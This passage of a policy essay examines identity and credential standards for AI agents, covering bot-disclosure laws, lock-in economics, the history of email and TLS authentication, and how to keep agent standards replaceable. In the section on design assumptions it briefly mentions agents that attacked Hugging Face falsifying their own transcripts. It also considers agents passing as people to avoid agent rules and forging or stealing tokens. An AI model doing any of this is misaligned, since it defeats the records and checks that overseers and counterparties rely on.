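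Even a disclosure law can threaten anonymity if somebody has to enforce it against suspected bots. An early version of SB 1001 would have required platforms to investigate reports of undisclosed bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that people wrongly reported as bots might have to identify themselves to prove they were human. The legislature removed the platforms' duty before passing the law. This protected anonymous users but left the law with much less enforcement.

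People who run bots that only read websites can have good reasons for anonymity too. Brown mentions researchers studying discrimination in prices, lawyers gathering evidence, and archives saving pages before they disappear. A landlord who charges some groups more could show different prices to a bot he knows is a researcher's. EFF adds that its own privacy tool crawls websites anonymously to find trackers, and that Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation there.

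Some of the examples are less convincing. *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that analysed more than 31,000 financial disclosures by US officials. The investigation shows how much journalists depend on automated collection, but it doesn't show that the newspaper had to hide its name to collect official records. The paper also describes the federal bill as forcing anyone who uses automated tools to access a website to identify themselves and their purposes. The prohibitions that Brown quotes are narrower, though a court could interpret a "burden" on a website's commercial operation very broadly.

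Publishers also have a real grievance. Tobitt cites the network company Fastly's finding that bots make up 49% of website traffic and that 99% of bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable. Fastly sells bot protection, and "unverifiable" could include many harmless visitors, but websites still have to pay to serve them all.

A registry that held names in escrow would address part of the conflict, because the landlord would not learn the researcher's name. The researcher's protection would depend on the rules for opening the escrow. In August, EFF and other civil society groups urged New York's governor to reject the crawler bill. One of EFF's objections is that news companies could get subpoenas to unmask crawlers without showing misconduct or actual injury. Under such a rule, a newspaper could unmask a critic whose bot had done nothing wrong.

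Escrow also doesn't prevent a website from avoiding scrutiny by blocking every bot that discloses it is one. The landlord could refuse all automated visitors and so keep out the researcher without knowing her name. A law requiring disclosure might therefore also need exceptions for research and journalism, or a right of access like the one in the AI AGENT Act.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reduced anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowing and make people less willing to express new ideas. They conclude that tying agents to legal identities may not suit every use. Identity requirements for agents that make payments would probably face the fewest legal objections, because banks already have to identify their customers and a payment order has little in common with anonymous speech.

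## Could standards set now suit only weak agents and prove hard to replace?

Once banks, websites and courts rely on one way of identifying agents, replacing it requires all of them to switch. A standard that fits the agents of 2026 may therefore stay in use when agents are far more capable, even if everyone can see that it no longer fits. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often inferior standards survive this way. Internet standards are a better guide, because engineers have replaced some of them several times and struggled for decades to repair others.

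### Why a worse standard can last

In Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), people choose one after another between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it, a property economists call *increasing returns*. Some people prefer technology A and others technology B, and they arrive in a random order. If enough people who prefer A happen to arrive early, A gets so far ahead that everyone after them chooses it, including those who would have preferred B.

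The technology that wins need not be the more efficient one, and standard taxes or subsidies may not displace it. Expectations can strengthen its lead, because people who think it will win have another reason to choose it. An earlier working paper, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), adds that the outcome can be inefficient even if every individual chooses rationally.

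Some invented numbers show how this could affect agent credentials. Suppose a credential format is worth its own quality to a shop, plus 0.01 for every other business that accepts it. The old format has a quality of 5, the new one has a quality of 8, and there are 1,000 other businesses. If m of them have already switched, the formats are worth:

- Old: 5 + 0.01 × (1,000 − m)
- New: 8 + 0.01 × m

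If every business switched to the new format, each would have 18, but the first to switch would go from 15 to 8. Switching becomes the better choice only when more than 350 others have done it, so nobody wants to be among the first 350. A company that chooses the format for 400 of these businesses could solve the problem by switching them all at once.

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that the QWERTY layout gained an early lead and kept it because typists learned it and firms bought machines that those typists could use. But *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) finds virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, Dvorak. Three ergonomic studies it cites put Dvorak's speed advantage at only 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%.

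Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes later laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that theorists worry about lock-in more than real markets justify.

The sceptics are probably right that people abandon a bad standard when the gain is large enough. In the example above, if the new format had a quality of 16, the first business would switch without waiting for anyone. But an agent credential is more like a railway gauge than a keyboard layout, because a typist can change layout alone and her letters look the same. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the railways it connects to use it. Similarly, an agent credential is worth little if the bank receiving it cannot read it.

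David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct rather than trying to predict their effects.

The US effort to find standards for agents began on the side of this dilemma where little is known about the technology. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking in a concept paper how AI agents differ from other software agents.

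### Email took four decades to authenticate

The main protocol for sending email dates from 1982. The sender's software states whom a message is from, and the original protocol gives the receiving server no way to check. Engineers added checks later, in layers:

- **SPF**, from the mid-2000s, lets the owner of a domain such as example.com publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM**, from 2007, adds a signature to each message, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain publishes.
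- **DMARC**, from 2012, lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails the checks.

The standards for authenticating email were all optional. Senders gained little from signing their mail while receivers still accepted unsigned mail, and receivers who refused unsigned mail would have lost genuine messages. Forged email usually deceived someone other than the senders and receivers who would have had to pay for the upgrade. A large total gain from switching is therefore not enough to make people switch if the gain goes to someone else.

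Old uses of email also made the checks harder to enforce. In 2014, Yahoo asked receivers to reject mail that claimed to come from yahoo.com but failed the checks. This stopped forgeries but also disrupted mailing lists, which resend members' messages from their own servers and often alter them slightly.

Google and Yahoo did not begin requiring SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders (for Gmail, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day) until February 2024. By then, a few companies handled so much of the world's mail that senders had to comply. Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%.

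Chan and colleagues use a different precedent, the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce where they can deliver traffic. Any network can announce a route to any other, and the protocol itself provides no way to verify that the route exists. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out routing information that took YouTube down worldwide. Engineers have designed a verifiable version, but networks have been slow to adopt it because it brings benefits only once enough of them use it, and a network that abandoned the common protocol would lose important traffic.

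### Web encryption has replaced itself several times

The encryption behind HTTPS began with an equally weak design. Netscape released the first public version in 1995, and engineers have since released five successors, most recently TLS 1.3 in 2018. Modern browsers refuse the oldest four of these six versions.

One is *version negotiation*. When a browser connects to a website, it lists the versions it supports, and the website picks one that both can use. A website could therefore add a new version without losing visitors with old browsers. In the example with 1,000 businesses, the first to adopt the new format could keep accepting the old one, so it would no longer fall from 15 to 8.

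Certificates also expire, so if issuers stop using an old method, it disappears as websites renew their certificates. The maximum lifetime of a public web certificate was 39 months in 2015. It fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029.

Finally, a few browser makers could force the remaining websites to move to newer versions of TLS. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would stop supporting the two oldest versions in 2020, and a website that hadn't upgraded by then would have lost nearly all its visitors.

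The replacement of SHA-1, an older hash function, shows how well this works and what its limits are. Certificate signatures relied on SHA-1, so anyone who could produce two certificates with the same hash might pass off a false one as genuine. Cryptographers reported a serious weakness in 2005. Issuers stopped using SHA-1 for new public web certificates at the start of 2016, and Chrome stopped accepting it in January 2017. About a month later, researchers published the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

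The web moved to newer certificates in time, but it needed twelve years' warning. Even then, thousands of card payment terminals were not ready, and in 2016 Mozilla agreed to an exception for the payment company Worldpay, whose terminals could not handle the newer certificates.

Even version negotiation can stop working if nobody uses it. While testing TLS 1.3, engineers found that some security devices between browsers and websites broke connections with an unfamiliar version number, so they had to disguise the new version as the previous one. Chrome now adds random, meaningless values to its lists of supported options so that manufacturers find out at once if their devices reject anything new.

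Agent standards have so far been easier to repair than email. According to South's paper for the OpenID Foundation, the first design of MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, also lacked authentication. Its developers added a way to authorise users in March 2025, about four months after MCP's release, and MCP clients and servers agree on a version when they connect. However, few users depended on the original design when the developers made this change.

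It is less clear who could force a change across all agent credentials. *AI Identity* finds that vendors issue and check these credentials in incompatible formats, trust different issuers and define delegation differently. Chan and colleagues point out that incompatibility can benefit a dominant company by shutting out competitors. A restaurant can't move its reviews from Yelp to Google, and a company might similarly prevent an agent from moving its reputation to another platform.

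### What current designs take for granted

Today's standards and proposals rely, to different degrees, on six assumptions that may not hold for more capable agents:

| Assumption | What breaks if it fails | Can people change it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has one principal | A token has no correct name for a team's agent or two merged agents | The token, easily; rules on who is liable, slowly |
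| A person approves key steps | Requests arrive faster than anyone can judge them | Software settings, easily; laws that rely on approval, slowly |
| Sessions are stable | Work outlasts a login or moves between copies | Mostly, though old login systems may remain |
| Services can tell agents from people | Agents use the human entrance and avoid agent rules | Only by checking people too |
| A fixed list can describe permissions | New skills or combinations make old permissions dangerous | Easily if one system makes the decisions, slowly if every service has its own list |
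| Agents report truthfully | Logs and stated purposes contain false entries | For future records, yes; for past ones, no |

The assumption about sessions is already failing. *AI Identity* evaluates ten standards, regulations and guidance documents and rejects only SAML outright. SAML is an older system that lets employees log in once to use many services, and it is designed for a person using a browser. Agents may exist for seconds or indefinitely, according to Biometric Update's report on the Kantara Initiative. South's paper notes that a long task can last longer than its access token, so the agent needs a safe way to renew it. Time limits also suit fast agents poorly, because an agent can do a great deal in an hour. The paper suggests limiting the number of operations instead.

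Designers seem most reluctant to give up the assumption that a human will approve an agent's actions. South's paper gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to whatever attracts the most clicks. The agent could then make hundreds of separate changes to bids and campaigns within seconds. For risky steps, the paper recommends a standard called CIBA, in which the agent sends a request to the user's phone and continues with other work while it waits. *AI Identity* argues that this cannot keep up with autonomous agents. South's paper would have users set general rules in advance and approve only unusual requests by phone, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. But more capable agents will attempt more things that the rules don't cover, so the number of unusual requests may grow.

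Dropping the assumption that every agent has a principal can be worse than keeping it. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry in which an agent may have a human operator but doesn't need one. This would accommodate agents that outlive their operators or never had any, but a bank could verify an agent's identity and still have nobody to hold responsible. For payments, the assumption is worth enforcing even if some agents don't fit it.

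A better token would not let services tell agents from people, because an agent that passes as a person doesn't present one. A service could ask every visitor for a credential, but that would burden human customers with a standard meant for machines.

The assumption that agents report truthfully is the easiest to drop now. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own transcripts. According to Biometric Update, NIST's October tenets already call for a record that the agent cannot alter, so a design that relies on the agent's own account would already be outdated when adopted.

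The people writing the standards disagree about how to handle these problems. *AI Identity* argues that designers must start from first principles, because nobody can work out what agents need by extending systems built for humans. At the Authenticate conference, Biometric Update reports, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that most of those NIST has heard from prefer to adapt existing standards, though some want revolutionary ones. NIST argues that building on existing standards will prepare organisations better for later challenges.

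The history of email and web encryption suggests that adapting existing standards is better than starting afresh for most of the technical parts. Familiar standards already have users, and their designers have learned from years of attacks. *AI Identity* also gives this view some support, because it rates one existing method of identifying running software as ready for use, although that method does not cover what the software is permitted to do. Starting afresh makes more sense for chains of delegation across companies, where no widely used standard exists to lock anyone in.

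### Registries, legal presumptions and chips

A bank can replace a token format with a software update if its partners update too, and it can add a field to a log even more easily. Other choices are much harder to reverse, and a capable agent can make them obsolete without breaking any cryptography.

Control of an agent registry, for example, could be hard to change. Drake models his system on the internet's domain names, with one authority that sets policy, operators that keep the databases, and competing registrars that deal with agents. In 1998, the US government announced that it would hand its role in overseeing the domain name system to the private sector. It expected to finish by 2000 but took until 2016. If one company or country controlled the main registry of agents, others might have to wait as long for a change, however much agents changed in the meantime.

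Legal presumptions can last just as long. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. More than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted in cases that relied on data from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system. Defendants often lacked the records they needed to challenge the data. In 2025, long after the faults became public, the government was still gathering evidence on whether to change the presumption.

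A court or legislature could adopt a presumption that any purchase with a valid delegation token binds the user. That would be reasonable while agents rarely misuse tokens. If agents became good at stealing tokens or steering each other into bad purchases, victims would have to prove what had happened inside someone else's software, and replacing the token format would not remove that burden.

Standards tied to hardware could also be hard to replace, because hardware lasts. Drake's draft would tie each agent's identity, where possible, to a key inside a security chip, so 10,000 identities would require 10,000 devices. This makes Sybil attacks expensive, though an agent that could take over other people's devices might avoid the cost. The draft also makes identities permanent. The registry can cut an identity's link to a lost or compromised device, but it never revokes the identity, which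 keeps its reputation forever. The system would therefore be hard to correct if one lasting identity turns out to be the wrong way to describe an agent that keeps copying and changing itself. The draft is an individual submission and was due to lapse on 24 November 2026, so designers can still avoid these choices.

In 2017, researchers discovered a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards that let an attacker calculate the cards' secret keys from their public keys. The government suspended the affected certificates and let people update their cards over the internet. It would have had to replace the cards if the chips had not been able to run a different algorithm.

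### How fast do standards move compared with agents?

NIST published its concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and Booth's post with the design tenets on 27 October, almost nine months later. In May, AISI estimated that the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the increase over the same period would be

2^(8.7 ÷ 4.2) ≈ 4

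If a model could manage a two-hour task in February, its successor could manage an eight-hour task by the end of October. A token lifetime set by a standard to cover a whole task could then run out before the agent has finished a quarter of it.

The comparison is only rough. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so an agent may finish an eight-hour task in minutes. Task length is also a poor measure of how well agents can steal credentials or pass as people, and AISI's rate may not have held after May. Between the two dates, NIST was reading responses to the paper and consulting people who build these systems.

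However, the tenets are principles, which take less time to write than technical standards. Biometric Update reports that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, and that NIST still plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide. TLS 1.3 took more than four years from first draft to published standard, and websites then needed time to adopt it.

A standard doesn't have to change whenever agents improve, though. A €500 spending limit works the same way for an agent that can complete two-hour tasks and one that can complete eight-hour tasks. The gap in speed between agent progress and standard-setting matters most for the parts of a standard that depend on what agents can't yet do. A standard that relies on agents being bad at using websites could be out of date before a committee has finished it.

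### The case for acting now

If public bodies wait until agents are better understood, customers may settle first on a vendor's design that nobody chose for its safety. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta already sell identity systems for agents, and South's paper warns that proprietary designs could force developers to connect to each one separately. Chan and colleagues note that large companies can use their existing networks to spread a protocol, while a smaller rival may fail even with a better one. Google, for example, introduced its protocol for communication between agents with a number of large business partners. As in Arthur's model, customers who expect the leading protocol to win then have more reason to adopt it.

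Chan and colleagues give a more specific reason to build agent channels, the separate website entrances for agents, early. Clumsy agents need a simpler entrance, so shops and agent developers would get into the habit of using these channels before agents become skilled enough to do without them.

Part of that opportunity has probably passed, since Perplexity's Comet was already shopping through customers' ordinary Amazon accounts in 2025. Websites can still attract agents to dedicated channels with higher limits or faster service, but they have to pay for those benefits, which they didn't need to offer when agents were too clumsy to use ordinary pages well. Habit may also do little to keep an agent in these channels if its operator wants to avoid an ID. The argument for early agent channels is therefore strongest for ordinary commercial agents, whose developers would have to redesign a working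 product to leave.

The same reasoning does not apply to all infrastructure. Chan and colleagues give *commitment devices* as an example of infrastructure that can wait. These would enforce promises between agents, such as an agreement to pay for a shared project if enough others do. They are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. Until then, designers would have to guess what such agents need, and few businesses would lose anything by waiting. Tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions are also different, because a company can adopt or drop one without coordinating with others. A bad early version is therefore unlikely to be hard to replace.

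Early action is easiest to justify when a system needs many users and people can still replace its parts. A standard way to attach an identifier to a request meets both conditions. A worldwide registry of permanent identities also needs many users, but it would be much harder to undo, so a trial limited to one industry and a few years would be safer.

### How to keep replacement possible

Chan and colleagues conclude that agent infrastructure will need procedures for updating it. The internet's history suggests including a version number in every credential and giving both sides a way to agree on which version to use. But a capable agent could avoid a check by claiming to support only the weakest version, a trick attackers have used against web encryption. Each old version therefore needs a date after which counterparties refuse it.

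Designers should also keep facts that change out of the permanent identifier. Drake does this well by leaving an agent's capabilities, role and level of trust out of its identifier and putting them in separate statements that an issuer can update. If an identifier contained the word "low-risk", the agent would need a new name after an upgrade that made it riskier, or would permanently carry a false description.

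Another protection, recommended in South's paper, is to have a central service decide what an agent may do and a separate *gateway* block requests the service has not approved. A company can then change its rules in one place. The gateway can also translate a new type of token into the password-like key that an older program expects, so the company can adopt a new standard without rewriting the programs behind it.

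Suppose that in 2029 agents learn to forge a widely used delegation token. If designers had followed this advice, the replacement might go like this:

1. The standards body publishes version 2 and announces that version 1 will end in 60 days.
2. Banks and shops update their gateways to accept both versions, while their older programs stay as they are.
3. Issuers stop producing version 1 tokens. Because each lasts at most a day, honest agents soon have none left.
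4. Card networks and large banks refuse version 1 on the announced date, and smaller businesses follow because their payments would otherwise fail.

Sixty days could still be too long if agents were forging thousands of tokens a day. Banks would need emergency powers to immediately refuse version 1 for large payments, even though this would block some honest customers.

Laws and registries also need to be replaceable. A law can require banks to be able to identify who is responsible for an agent's payment, and leave the type of token to a standard that regulators can update. It can also set any presumption about agents to expire after, say, three years, so that legislators have to review it. Contracts with registry operators can require them to hand over their records in a usable form if they are replaced. Drake's draft already has a procedure for moving an agent between registrars with its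 reputation intact, and the authority at the top would need a similar procedure.
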